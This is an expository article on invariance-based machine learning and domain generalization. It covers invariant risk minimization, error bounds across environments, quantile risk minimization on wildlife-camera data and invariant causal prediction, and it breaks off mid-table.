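# Assumptions about how environments vary in invariance-based learning

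## Environments, invariant predictors and what training data cannot show

Invariance-based learning is a family of machine-learning methods for prediction under conditions that differ from those of the training data. These methods take data from several sources (hospitals, cameras, countries, runs of an experiment), look for relations between inputs and target that hold in all of them, and drop the relations that change between sources. Researchers in causal inference developed the idea for data with a modest number of named variables, and later work extended it to inputs such as images, where a single pixel means little by itself. People who use these methods hope that relations that held in all the known conditions will also hold in new ones. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how conditions can vary outside the training data, which people have to make assumptions about.

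*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can therefore reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows in one and 90% of the cows in the other stand on green pasture. The link between cows and green is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, which suggests that it could vary more elsewhere. What a cow looks like is the same in both. Standard practice loses this evidence because it shuffles all the photographs together before training.

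Real image classifiers can fail in the way the cow thought experiment describes. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image recogniser a picture of a cow on a beach, and it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". They also trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of the images from camera locations it had trained on and 41% of those from new locations, though the species and the region were the same. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, so the wider scenery did not account for the whole gap.

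Since 2018, models have been trained on vastly more varied images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 real-image questions with a misleading context. All 15 scored below the 41% expected from random guessing. Selection partly explains these low scores, since the questions were drawn from the mistakes of one of the models, GPT-4o. But OpenAI's o3, which was not used in the selection, still scored 29%, compared with 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related to the object, and *Stranger Things* (2026) calls the underlying tendency "typicality bias".

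### The basic terms

An environment (many papers write "domain") is one set of conditions under which someone collects data. Each environment e has its own joint distribution of inputs X and target Y. The risk of a predictor f in e, written R_e(f), is its expected loss there, where the loss is a number that grows with the size of the mistake. The training environments, E_tr, are those from which the learner has data. The set E_all contains every environment in which the predictor is meant to work, including the training ones, and most of these are unseen. Arjovsky and colleagues define E_all broadly enough to include environments in which someone has switched off the Sun.

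Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data. Invariance-based methods usually aim for a low worst-case risk, which is the largest R_e(f) over all environments e in E_all.

A predictor can be split into a representation and a prediction rule. The representation is a function of the inputs, such as "the shape of the animal", and the rule turns the value of that function into an answer. Together they form an invariant predictor across a set of environments if the same rule is the best possible one for that representation in every environment of the set. For the usual loss functions, this means that the expected value of the target Y, given the value of the representation, is the same in each environment, at least for values that occur in each. A feature whose relation to the target changes between environments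 is an environmental feature. The literature often calls such features spurious, which is a little misleading, since they can predict very well as long as that relation stays the same.

Invariance is relative to a set of environments, so a predictor can be invariant across E_tr but not across E_all.

Arjovsky and colleagues use two ideas from causal inference to describe where environments come from. A structural equation model is a list of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. An intervention changes one or more of those equations, and each intervention produces a new environment. E_all contains every environment that an intervention can produce, subject to three restrictions: no variable may cause itself through a loop, the expected value of Y given its direct causes must stay the same, and the noise in Y must stay within a finite range.

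### A three-variable example

The cow example has an awkward feature, which Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, points out. Shape identifies a cow perfectly and background only nine times in ten, so with unlimited data from a single country ordinary training would settle on shape anyway. A harder case is one in which the environmental feature really is the better predictor in training. Arjovsky and colleagues give one with three variables:

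- X1 = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²
- X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

So X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The task is to predict Y from a weighted sum of X1 and X2, with squared error as the loss. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The equations determine the errors and the best weights in each environment, which are 1/(σ² + 1) on X1 and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X2.

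| Inputs used | Best weights, σ² = 10 | Best weights, σ² = 20 | Squared error in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |
| X2 only | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X1 only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |

Only the regression on X1 has the same weight in both environments, but its error on the training data is ten to twenty times that of the other two regressions. This is because X2 is a copy of Y with a little noise added, which makes it an excellent predictor when Y varies a lot.

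ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives weights of about 0.06 on X1 and 0.94 on X2. Minimising the larger of the two training risks also leaves most of the weight on X2. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to reweighting the environments, and any mixture of the two gives X2 a weight of at least 0.91. Looking for a representation with the same distribution everywhere, a common approach in domain adaptation, does not help either, because the variance of X1 differs between the environments, although the relation from X1 to Y is stable.

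Putting weight on X2 can make predictions much worse in a new environment. Suppose σ² falls to 0.1, so that the noise in Y is much smaller than the noise in X2, whose variance is still 1. The X1 rule now has an error of 0.1, while the pooled rule has an error of 0.88, mostly from the noise in X2. If an intervention sets X2 to a million, the pooled rule predicts a Y of about 940,000. Since X2 can be arbitrarily large, every rule with a non-zero weight on X2 has unlimited worst-case risk over this E_all. The X1 rule never has an error above the largest permitted σ². Whether its larger training error is worth accepting depends entirely on whether such environments belong in E_all, which the data for σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 cannot show.

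### From training error to test error in two steps

Arjovsky's thesis sets out what must be true for a learner with a seemingly invariant representation and low training error to also have low error in new environments.

The first ingredient is a number d_INV for how far the representation falls short of invariance across E_all. Fix a value of the representation and compare the distribution of Y, given that value, in two environments. The thesis measures the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event; it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Let d_INV be an upper limit on this distance for every value of the representation and every pair of environments in E_all. Let d_ERR be an upper limit on the expected training loss, again at every value of the representation, and let C be the largest loss possible.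 Then in any environment of E_all

test error ≤ d_ERR + C·d_INV.

The limit can be proved by considering each value of the representation separately. At a given value, the expected training loss is at most d_ERR. Moving to the test environment shifts at most a share d_INV of the probability between outcomes of Y, and each unit of probability shifted adds at most C to the loss. The expected test loss at each value is therefore at most d_ERR + C·d_INV, so the average test loss is also within this limit, however often each value occurs in the test environment.

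If every wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, then C = 1. With d_ERR = 0.05 and d_INV = 0.02, the predictor errs at most 7% of the time in any environment, seen or unseen. Raising d_INV to 0.5 raises the limit to 55%, which is too high to be useful.

The result requires training error to be low at every value of the representation, not just on average. For example, a representation might have a common value that covers 95% of the training cases with an error of 2%, and a rare value that covers the other 5% with an error of 60%. The average training error is 4.9%, but a test environment made up entirely of the rare value has an error of 60%, even if the invariance is perfect and d_INV is zero.

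We can apply the bound to the cow example, with background as the representation. For the arithmetic, we assume that half the animals are cows and that, in each country, camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. In the 90% country, the rule "green means cow, sand means camel" errs 10% of the time on either background. The probability that an animal on grass is a cow is 0.9 there and 0.8 in the other country, a distance of 0.1. The bound is therefore 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which equals the rule's error in the 80% country. Across these two countries, background looks like a slightly imperfect invariance that a practitioner might well accept. But in a coastal country where only 10% of the cows stand on grass, the distance from the 90% country is 0.8, the bound rises to 0.9, and the rule errs 90% of the time.

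No one could have calculated the figure of 0.8 from the first two countries' photographs. d_INV is a maximum over all pairs of environments in E_all, and the training data give only the maximum over pairs in E_tr, which can be smaller by any amount. Adding training environments may raise the estimate, but however many are added, they can't give an upper bound on d_INV without some assumption about the remaining environments. Training data alone can therefore refute an invariance but not establish one. Arjovsky calls invariance across E_all "a priori unverifiable" and therefore separates what an algorithm can do from what must be assumed. An algorithm can look for low error and invariance across E_tr, but assumptions are needed to conclude that invariance across E_tr implies invariance across E_all. The bound then implies low error across E_all.

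### Two worlds with the same training data

To illustrate the gap, suppose the only usable input is the colour of the animal's coat, dark or pale. In both training countries, half the animals are dark, 95% of the dark ones are cows, and 95% of the pale ones are camels. Because the relation is the same in both countries, coat colour passes any test of invariance across E_tr.

In world A, coat colour follows from the biology of the species, and a third country shows the same 95%. In world B, coat colour follows a breeding fashion that the two training countries happen to share. Breeders in the third country prefer the opposite, so only 5% of the dark animals there are cows and 5% of the pale ones are camels. A learner gets identical training data in the two worlds, so it produces the same predictor in both. If that predictor labels dark animals cows and pale ones camels, it is wrong 5% of the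 time in A and 95% of the time in B. If it does the reverse, the two figures swap. Any predictor's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

More photographs from the training countries would not help. Unlabelled photographs from the third country would not help either, because half the animals in that country are dark in both worlds.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) bounds a classifier's error in a target environment by the sum of three terms: its error in the source environment, a measure of how far the inputs of the two environments differ, and λ, the smallest combined source and target error that any single classifier under consideration can achieve. In both worlds, the coat-colour rule has a source error of 0.05 and the inputs do not differ. In world A, λ is 0.10. In world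 B it is 1, because every rule that does well in the training countries does equally badly in the third. Only λ differs between the world where the rule succeeds and the world where it fails, and nobody can compute λ without labels from the target.

The gap remains even under the mild and natural assumption that the correct label for any given input is the same everywhere, which World B violates. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this with a construction that places the training and test inputs at different points, interleaved as closely as one likes, like odd and even numbers on a fine ruler. Two labellings agree on all the odd points, where the training inputs lie, and disagree on all the even points, where the test inputs lie. Both satisfy the assumption, since no point has one label in training and another in testing. A learner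 cannot tell them apart, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs, so any learner has a test error of at least one half on one of the two. Also assuming that the two sets of inputs are close together does not help, because they already are in this construction.

Newer methods work under the same limit. In *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) observe that without information relating source and target, no rule on the source controls the target risk. Given unlimited data and perfect optimization, their method has the lowest possible worst-case risk over a set of plausible targets, but this guarantee rests partly on a condition about which inputs can occur in the target environment. They can enforce that condition between pairs of training environments, but they acknowledge that they have to assume it for the target.

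### What an assumption can specify

An assumption about environments can provide the missing connection by specifying which environments are possible, how probable they are, and how varied the training environments are. Each can change which predictor one should prefer, as the three-variable example can illustrate.

If σ² varies only between 10 and 20 and nothing interferes with X2, the pooled weights (0.06, 0.94) give an error within 1% of the best achievable, while using X1 alone gives an error more than ten times as large. Using X1 alone does better only when E_all, the set of possible environments, also contains interventions on X2. Calling X2 "spurious" therefore assumes something about which environments E_all contains.

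Probabilities matter because a possible environment may be rare. For example, if σ² is fixed at 15 and a broken sensor reports X2 as zero in some environments, the pooled rule has an error of 0.94 where the sensor works and 28 where it does not, while the X1 rule has an error of 15 in both cases. The X1 rule has the lower worst-case risk however rarely sensors break, but the pooled rule has the lower average risk until about half of all environments have a broken sensor. Arjovsky prefers to use the worst case because people can rarely write down what they know about future environments as a probability distribution, and because the resulting averages are often impossible to compute. Other researchers assume such a distribution, Q, and treat the training environments as draws from it.

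Suppose the training environments did not vary, and both had σ² = 10. The best weights on (X1, X2) would be (0.09, 0.91) in each, so the regression on both variables would look exactly as invariant as the regression on X1, with a tenth of the error. Any sensible learner would choose it. Two random halves of one dataset have the same problem because they come from the same distribution. Splitting the data by a measured variable creates differences, but they can be the wrong kind. Grouping the records by X2, which is an effect of Y, makes the relation between X1 and Y differ between groups and so removes the one invariance worth finding.

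## Environments as random draws from one distribution

In world B, nothing connects the third country to the two training countries, so a learner has no reason to expect a reversal there. One way to connect them is to assume that the training environments and the environments where people later use the predictor are all independent draws from one probability distribution Q over E_all. Common surprises would then probably have appeared in training already. If a tenth of all countries had the reversed breeding fashion, thirty training countries would include at least one of them with 96% probability.

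*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) uses iWildCam, a dataset of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in which the task is to name the animal, out of 182 species. Each camera is one environment, with 243 for training and 48 others for testing. Differences between cameras affect accuracy. A classifier that Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained on similar photographs made about twice as many errors at new locations as at locations seen in training. Here Q is a distribution over cameras, and each test camera is assumed to be a fresh draw from it.

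This assumption is appealing because it puts no limit on how cameras may differ. A new camera might face a river or work mostly at night, as long as such cameras are as common in training as they are later. Eastwood and colleagues prefer this to assumptions that allow only certain types of shift, which they consider hard to justify and impossible to test when nobody knows what drives the shifts. But the assumption about Q is also hard to test with training data, because any collection of training cameras could be a set of independent draws from some Q if we ignore dates and locations. The assumption can still easily be false, since later cameras may not be drawn from the same Q.

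### From the average environment to most environments

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, set up the problem this way for blood tests. In flow cytometry, a machine measures several attributes of each cell in a sample, and someone then marks which cells are, for example, lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The measurements vary between people, so each patient is an environment. The aim is to mark a new patient's cells automatically, using cells from other patients that experts have already marked. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, describe the 2011 work as the origin of the field. They note that it relied on some similarity between patients and guaranteed low risk only on average over new patients.

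Arjovsky points out that when environments are independent draws from one distribution Q, and nothing else is known about them, ERM is essentially the best available method for minimizing average risk, so looking for invariances would bring no particular advantage. Arjovsky nevertheless finds ERM's assumptions too strong, because they require training and test environments to come from the same Q. They are also too weak, in Arjovsky's view, because they allow Q to be any distribution, whereas the environments of real problems usually have a lot in common, such as a shared causal mechanism.

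An average error can also hide failures in some environments. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a predictor with an average error of 25% that is perfect in three quarters of the environments and always wrong in the rest. They also compare a rule that errs 30% of the time in every environment with one that never errs in half of the environments and errs 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, in the other half. ERM chooses the second rule because its average error is lower, at 25%.

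The worst case over E_all is the other extreme, since a single bizarre camera can determine which predictor looks best. Eastwood and colleagues choose a criterion in between. They look for the predictor with the smallest t such that its risk is at most t in at least a share α of the environments, weighted by Q. This t is the α-quantile of the predictor's risk. With α = 0.5 it is the median risk, and with α = 1 it is the worst case, except that environments with probability zero are ignored.

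The choice of α can change which predictor a user prefers. Suppose predictor A has a risk of 0.2 at 95% of cameras and 3.0 at the other 5%, while predictor B has a risk of 1.0 everywhere. At α = 0.90, the quantile of risk is 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B, so the user prefers A. At α = 0.99, it is 3.0 for A and 1.0 for B, so the user prefers B. A's 0.90-quantile would still be 0.2 if its risk at the worst 5% of cameras were 300 instead of 3.0.

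### How quantile risk minimization works

Nobody knows Q, but Eastwood and colleagues get around this by looking only at a predictor's risks. If cameras are random draws, then the risk of a fixed predictor at a camera is a random number, and its distribution is one-dimensional however complicated the cameras are. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute the predictor's average loss at each of the m training cameras, which gives m numbers R_1, ..., R_m.
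2. Centre a bell curve of width b on each number and average the m curves. The result is an estimate of how risk varies over all cameras.
3. Find the value t that has a share α of this distribution below it.
4. Adjust the predictor so that t falls.

In symbols, step 3 solves (1/m) Σ Φ((t − R_i)/b) = α for t, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The bell curves used for smoothing in step 2 extend the estimated distribution beyond the largest training risk, which allows for future cameras worse than any seen so far. As α approaches 1, the estimated quantile grows without limit, at a rate that depends on the width b. Standard rules exist for choosing b, but Eastwood and colleagues note that each rule amounts to a different assumption about how bad unseen environments may be.

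They also prove that the estimate converges. Given m environments with n examples in each, with high probability the estimated α-quantile is within ε1 of the true quantile at the slightly lower level α − ε2, for all the predictors under consideration at once. The error ε1 shrinks as n grows, but ε2 shrinks only as m grows, so adding photographs from the same cameras does not reduce ε2.

We can estimate the rough size of ε2 from the simplest case, in which the predictor is fixed in advance, the risks are known exactly and there is no smoothing. With m environments, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality then limits the error in the quantile level to √(ln 40 / 2m) with 95% confidence. For 243 cameras this is 0.09, so an estimated 0.90-quantile could be anything from the 0.81-quantile to the 0.99-quantile. For three cameras it is 0.78, which makes the estimate almost uninformative. Eastwood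 and colleagues accept that the theorem needs many environments. With only a few, they write, α still controls how cautious the predictor is, but its interpretation as a probability becomes less precise.

As α approaches 1, the method comes to look for a kind of invariance, namely equal risk in every training environment. If the estimated distribution is a single normal distribution, for example, its α-quantile is the mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation. This multiple grows without limit as α approaches 1, so eventually the quantile stays low only if the risk is the same in every training environment. Eastwood and colleagues show that, in the limit, the method finds the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is constant. In a linear model, this predictor uses only the causes of Y, provided that the environments vary enough and the noise in Y is equally large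 in all of them.

Their simulation meets these conditions. It has the same structure as the earlier three-variable example, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, except that only the noise in X2 varies. With 1,000 simulated environments, the weight on X1 approached 1 and the weight on X2 approached 0 as α approached 1.

The original three-variable example does not meet them, because the noise in Y has variance σ², which differs between environments. There, the rule aX1 + bX2 has the risk

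σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b².

The risk is the same for every σ² only if both squares are zero, which requires b = 1 and a = 0. The only linear rule with constant risk therefore predicts Y = X2, so quantile minimization with α close to 1 moves towards X2, the environmental feature, and away from the cause. Predicting Y = X2 is a good choice, with a risk of 1 in every environment, as long as nothing interferes with X2.

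### The iWildCam results

Eastwood and colleagues trained predictors on iWildCam with several values of α and compared their risks at the 48 test cameras. The risks are average losses rather than error rates, so they can exceed 1.

| Training method | Mean risk | Median | 0.90-quantile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
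| Quantile, α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 5.26 |
| Quantile, α = 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

With α = 0.90, the 0.90-quantile of the risk was 1.81, a third lower than ERM's 2.73. The largest risk fell less, from 5.25 to 4.48, as expected, because the training objective doesn't depend on how high the risk is in the worst tenth of environments. Training with α = 0.99 reduced the largest risk to 3.55.

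However, three of the four quantile predictors in the table have a lower mean risk than ERM. This is unexpected because ERM is designed to minimize average risk, so it should have about the lowest mean risk on fresh draws from Q. Eastwood and colleagues suggest two explanations. The 48 cameras are a small sample and may be unrepresentative, or the test cameras may not be independent draws from Q, since the test environments in WILDS, the benchmark collection that includes iWildCam, tend to be harder than the training ones. Another possible factor is that pooled training gives more weight to cameras with more images.

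The rest of the table fits these doubts. The predictor trained with α = 0.90 had the lowest median risk, but the one trained for the median would have had it if the estimates were precise and the test cameras came from Q. In the simulation, where the researchers had chosen Q, each α gave the lowest risk at its own quantile. Chance could also explain a good deal of the results in the table. Only about five of the 48 cameras lie beyond the 0.90-quantile in the table, and even with perfect random sampling, the number beyond the true 0.90-quantile could easily be from one to nine.

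Results on a second dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, look closer to what the theory predicts. This collection of molecules has 44,930 training environments and 43,793 test environments. ERM had the lowest mean risk, 0.051 against 0.053 for α = 0.99, while α = 0.99 reduced the largest risk from 16.04 to 7.16. But because environments contain an average of 3.6 molecules, the largest of the 43,793 risks may depend on only one or two molecules.

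### How many environments are enough

Suppose now that the draws are genuine. How many training environments does it take before a learned predictor works in most new ones?

Dwork and colleagues answer this for yes-or-no classification. They assume that training and future environments are independent draws from one distribution, which may be any distribution over a given family of environments. They also assume that at least one rule under consideration has a tolerable error, say below 30%, in almost every environment. World B violates the second assumption because no rule has an error below 50% in both a training country and the third country.

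Their answer depends on a number they call the domain shattering dimension, which is defined for a chosen error threshold, such as 30%, and a margin, such as 5 percentage points. With these values, the class of rules shatters a set of environments if, however we divide the set into two groups, some rule has an error below 25% throughout one group and above 30% throughout the other. The dimension D is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. When D is large, success in some environments may be weak evidence of success in the others. When all the environments are nearly alike, D is at most 1, because no rule can have an error below 25% in one and above 30% in another.

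The learner picks the rule whose largest error over the m training environments is smallest. With probability 1 − δ, the share of Q in which this rule exceeds the threshold is at most of the order of

(D log² m + log(1/δ)) / m.

Dwork and colleagues prove a lower limit of the order of (D + log(1/δ)) / m, for a slightly enlarged family of environments and a stricter threshold, so no method can do much better in general. The gap between the two limits still matters for realistic numbers of environments. For 243 cameras and D = 10, D/m is about 4%, but D log² m / m exceeds 100% (with natural logarithms), which guarantees nothing. Both formulas also leave out constant factors, and D is generally hard to compute.

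The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of data points that the class can label in every possible way, and a class is learnable from random data points when this number is finite. Dwork and colleagues show that D is at most of the order of the VC dimension times log(1/margin). In principle, any class that is learnable from random data points is therefore also learnable from random environments, whatever those environments are like, provided that some rule in the class works in all of them.

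Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, seem at first to find the opposite. Their predictors return a set of labels, such as "deer or elk", when the conditions seen in training do not single out one. A predictor succeeds in an environment if, for every label, the set includes that label in a large enough share of the cases where it is correct. The environments are again independent draws from one distribution. Tsibulsky and colleagues show that if nothing restricts what an environment can be, linear rules with two or more inputs can shatter sets of environments of any size. No number of training environments then guarantees that the success rates seen in training are close to the true ones for all linear rules at once.

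The margin explains much of the difference. Tsibulsky and colleagues use a sharp threshold to classify each environment as a success or a failure, so a tiny change in performance can turn one into the other. In the theory of Dwork and colleagues, the limit on D also grows to infinity as the margin shrinks to zero. Getting a guarantee requires accepting some slack in the threshold or restricting the environments.

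Tsibulsky and colleagues take the second course. They assume that the inputs belonging to each label follow a Gaussian distribution in every environment. The centre of this distribution may move freely between environments, and its spread may grow or shrink, but its shape must stay the same. With K labels and d inputs, a number of training environments of the order of

K²(d + log(K/δ)) / ε²

is then enough. With probability 1 − δ, any linear rule that succeeds in all the training environments fails in at most a share ε of Q. If the omitted constant were 1, then two labels, ten inputs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 would require about 5,500 environments. For the 182 species of iWildCam, the figure would be in the tens of millions.

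Two papers from September 2026 do not use Q. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, treats the training environments as a given list of different distributions and assumes only that the examples are independent. Zheng derives how many examples are needed per environment. This number falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of environments, until it reaches a minimum that does not depend on m. The theorem behind this result is false as stated. It implies that, with enough examples, a single rule learned from all environments does about as well on average as the best separate rule for each. If we train on one of the original countries and the third country of world B, any single rule is wrong 50% of the time on average, however many photographs we use, while the best rule for each country is wrong only 5% of the time.

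Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, makes the same assumptions about the environments and studies training with a penalty on complex predictors, which should help when examples are scarce. The guarantee depends on how much replacing all the data from one environment can change a predictor's average training loss. This proof also has a problem. For a fixed predictor with losses between 0 and 1, the formula for m environments in effect overstates the number of examples by a factor of m², which is 100 for ten environments.

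Even if these errors were repaired, neither analysis would show that a predictor works in new environments. Because the analyses drop the assumption about Q, their bounds on the target risk contain an extra term for the average distance between the training and target distributions. This distance is unknown, and the assumption was meant to remove it. Zheng writes in both papers that "there is nothing we can do about this term" without data from the target.

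### What held-out cameras can establish

A team that has already trained its predictor can avoid most of this theory by testing it. Suppose the team fixes the predictor, tries it at m further cameras drawn independently from Q, and finds that it passes at every one, with a pass meaning, say, an error below 20%. Let p be the probability that the predictor fails at a random camera from Q. The chance of m passes in a row is (1 − p)^m. If p were so large that this chance was below 5%, the result would be very surprising, so with 95% confidence we can rule out such values. The largest value that remains is

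p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

| Held-out cameras, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three successes are compatible with a predictor that fails more often than it works, but forty-eight are quite strong evidence. This inference requires no theory about how cameras differ or how the predictor works. The team must choose the predictor before testing it, though, because the bound does not hold if they use the same cameras to choose between versions.

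The draws must also be independent. Suppose the 48 cameras stand at eight sites, six to a site, and the predictor always passes on all six cameras at a site or fails on all six. The team then has only eight independent observations, and the bound rises from 6% to 31%.

Now suppose that the test cameras are independent draws from Q, but that a tenth of the cameras in actual use are of a kind that Q never produces. Perhaps all the training and test cameras stand in forests and some of the new ones stand in marshes. The 48 successes have no bearing on the marshes, so we have to allow for failure at every camera there. The upper bound on the overall failure probability becomes

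0.9 × 6% + 10% ≈ 15%.

Testing at more cameras from Q hardly helps, because a thousand successes would reduce the 6% to 0.3% but leave the total above 10%.

We made up the figure of a tenth, and we cannot correct it from the test results. The bound would be 6% if the true share of marsh cameras were zero and 53% if it were a half. The 48 tests would look the same in both cases, because every test camera came from Q. To estimate the share, the team has to look at cameras in use.

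Suppose it does. It picks 29 of these cameras at random and finds that all of them stand in forests. By the same formula, the share of marsh cameras is at most about 10%, with 95% confidence. But a team that can visit 29 random deployment cameras could just as well test the predictor there. If it passed at all of them, the failure probability in actual use would be at most about 10%, which is better than the 15% from the longer route. (The longer route also combines two 95% statements, which are only sure to hold together with 90% confidence.)

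This makes the argument from Q circular. The assumption was meant to let people predict performance in new conditions without data from those conditions, but checking it requires such data. The 29 cameras don't solve this problem, because they support conclusions about next year's cameras only if those come from the same distribution as this year's.

### Ways out and what they presuppose

Eastwood and colleagues concede that the assumption of independent draws from one distribution is "rarely true in practice", since hospitals, for example, share funders and service providers. They propose making it true by design. A developer could pick 100 US hospitals at random, collect and label data from them, train the system with the desired α, and then deploy it in all US hospitals. Q is then the uniform distribution over the list of US hospitals. Shared funders are not a problem under random selection,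 because the conclusion concerns only the hospitals on the list. The proposal requires a complete list and hospitals that agree to take part. Eastwood and colleagues note that it would be expensive and slow, and that it offers no protection when new hospitals open. It also offers none when existing hospitals change their equipment.

Unlabelled inputs from the new conditions are often cheap, since a new camera produces photographs from its first day. They can reveal a marsh where all the training pictures show forest. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, make clear how far this goes. They too start from a distribution over environments, but they consider estimates of the average risk over it "uninformative" for a practical number of training environments, and conclude that one has to assume something about the test environments.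 Their bound on the risk in a new environment adds up four quantities:

- a weighted average of the training risks
- the distance from the new environment's inputs to the nearest mixture of the training environments' inputs
- the largest distance between the inputs of any two training environments
- the disagreement between the correct labels in the new environment and those in the mixture

Unlabelled photographs are enough to estimate both distances, but not the disagreement. The disagreement is zero if the same picture has the same correct label in every environment, which is plausible for species names. But as we saw in world B, unlabelled inputs help only if the changes that cause failures are visible in them. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether a predictor that adapts to unlabelled data from a new environment could work with fewer training environments than their lower limit requires.

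A few labelled examples from the new environment avoid this difficulty. If someone labels 59 randomly chosen photographs from a new camera and the predictor gets all of them right, its error at that camera is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. This requires no assumption about Q, but the 59 photographs have to represent the photographs the camera will take later, which they may not if they all date from one week in July. Each camera also needs its own labels, so 48 cameras would need 2,832.

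The examples could also serve to adapt the predictor. Arjovsky considers it promising to combine learned invariances with such fine-tuning, and works out how an ideal Bayesian learner would do this. It would use the training environments to infer what all environments share, and the examples from the new environment to infer what is specific to it. With few training environments, though, its conclusion about what is shared depends heavily on its prior beliefs about Q. Those beliefs must allow it to identify stable properties from only a few environments. It is not enough to assume only that a neural network of a certain design can represent each environment, because that leaves open how the environments relate to each other.

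Expert knowledge can sometimes supply the missing share directly. If a park service plans 200 new cameras and an ecologist sees that 20 of them will stand in marshes, an unfamiliar habitat, the share is a tenth, and it is known before anyone takes a photograph. But the count includes only differences that the ecologist thinks of, so it would miss a failure caused by a new camera model that renders colours differently. Predicting whether the classifier will fail in the marshes also requires some idea of what changes between a forest and a marsh and what stays the same.

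A team can also deploy the predictor, watch for failures and update it. If a tenth of the new cameras are of an unfamiliar kind, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the first 22 will be of that kind. For a kind that makes up one camera in a thousand, the same chance requires about 2,300 cameras. This approach assumes that someone checks enough predictions to notice the failures, that early failures do little harm, and that conditions change more slowly than the team can respond. These assumptions may be acceptable for wildlife counts, but in a hospital early failures can harm patients.

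Updating can also undermine the independence of the draws. Arjovsky calls the assumption of independent draws "a strong limitation" for many real settings, because earlier environments often influence later ones. A robot's current actions determine which situations it meets next, and a recommendation service that learns from its past users changes how future users behave. Datasets that different hospitals collected independently come closer to the assumption, in Arjovsky's view. Wildlife cameras may satisfy it too, but not if rangers move them to places where the classifier has reported rare animals, because the classifier's mistakes then affect where the next photographs are taken.

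## Invariant causal prediction: environments that leave the target's mechanism unchanged

One can specify what may change between environments without saying how often or by how much, whereas an assumption about Q concerns only how common each kind of environment is. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that a new environment may change the equation of any variable except the target.

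Suppose the target is a field's wheat yield, and its direct causes are rainfall and fertiliser. A drought changes rainfall and a subsidy changes fertiliser use, but neither changes how the yield depends on rainfall and fertiliser. A new seed variety does change this dependence, so the assumption rules it out.

Formally, there must be a set S* of recorded variables such that in every environment

Y = g(X_S*, ε),

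where X_S* stands for the variables in S*. The function g and the distribution of the noise ε are the same everywhere, and the noise is independent of X_S*. The inputs may have any distribution. In a structural equation model without hidden common causes, the direct causes of Y form such a set as long as no intervention touches the equation for Y. Nobody has to know which of the other equations changed.

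Invariant causal prediction's assumption is stricter than the condition of Arjovsky and colleagues, which allows the noise in Y to vary across environments. In their three-variable example, that noise differs between the two environments, so no set S* satisfies the assumption, even though X1 is the only cause of Y.

### Testing every subset

The procedure uses the assumption in reverse. If the direct causes give an unchanged relation, then a set of variables whose relation to Y changes cannot be the full set of direct causes. In the faster of two versions, Peters and colleagues proceed as follows:

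1. Choose a subset of the recorded variables, starting with the empty one, and fit a linear regression of Y on it to the pooled data.
2. Compute the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values of Y. Reject the subset if their mean or variance differs between environments by more than chance would explain, at a significance level α such as 5%.
3. Repeat this for every subset.
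4. Report the variables that appear in all the accepted subsets.

The slower version also checks whether the regression weights differ between environments.

A variant of the three-variable example, with constant noise in Y, shows why step 4 is needed:

- X1 = noise with variance v
- Y = X1 + noise with variance 1
- X2 = Y + noise with variance w

In the two training environments v is 1 and 4, while w is 1 in both.

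| Inputs used | Best weights, v = 1 | Best weights, v = 4 | Squared error in the two environments | Unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
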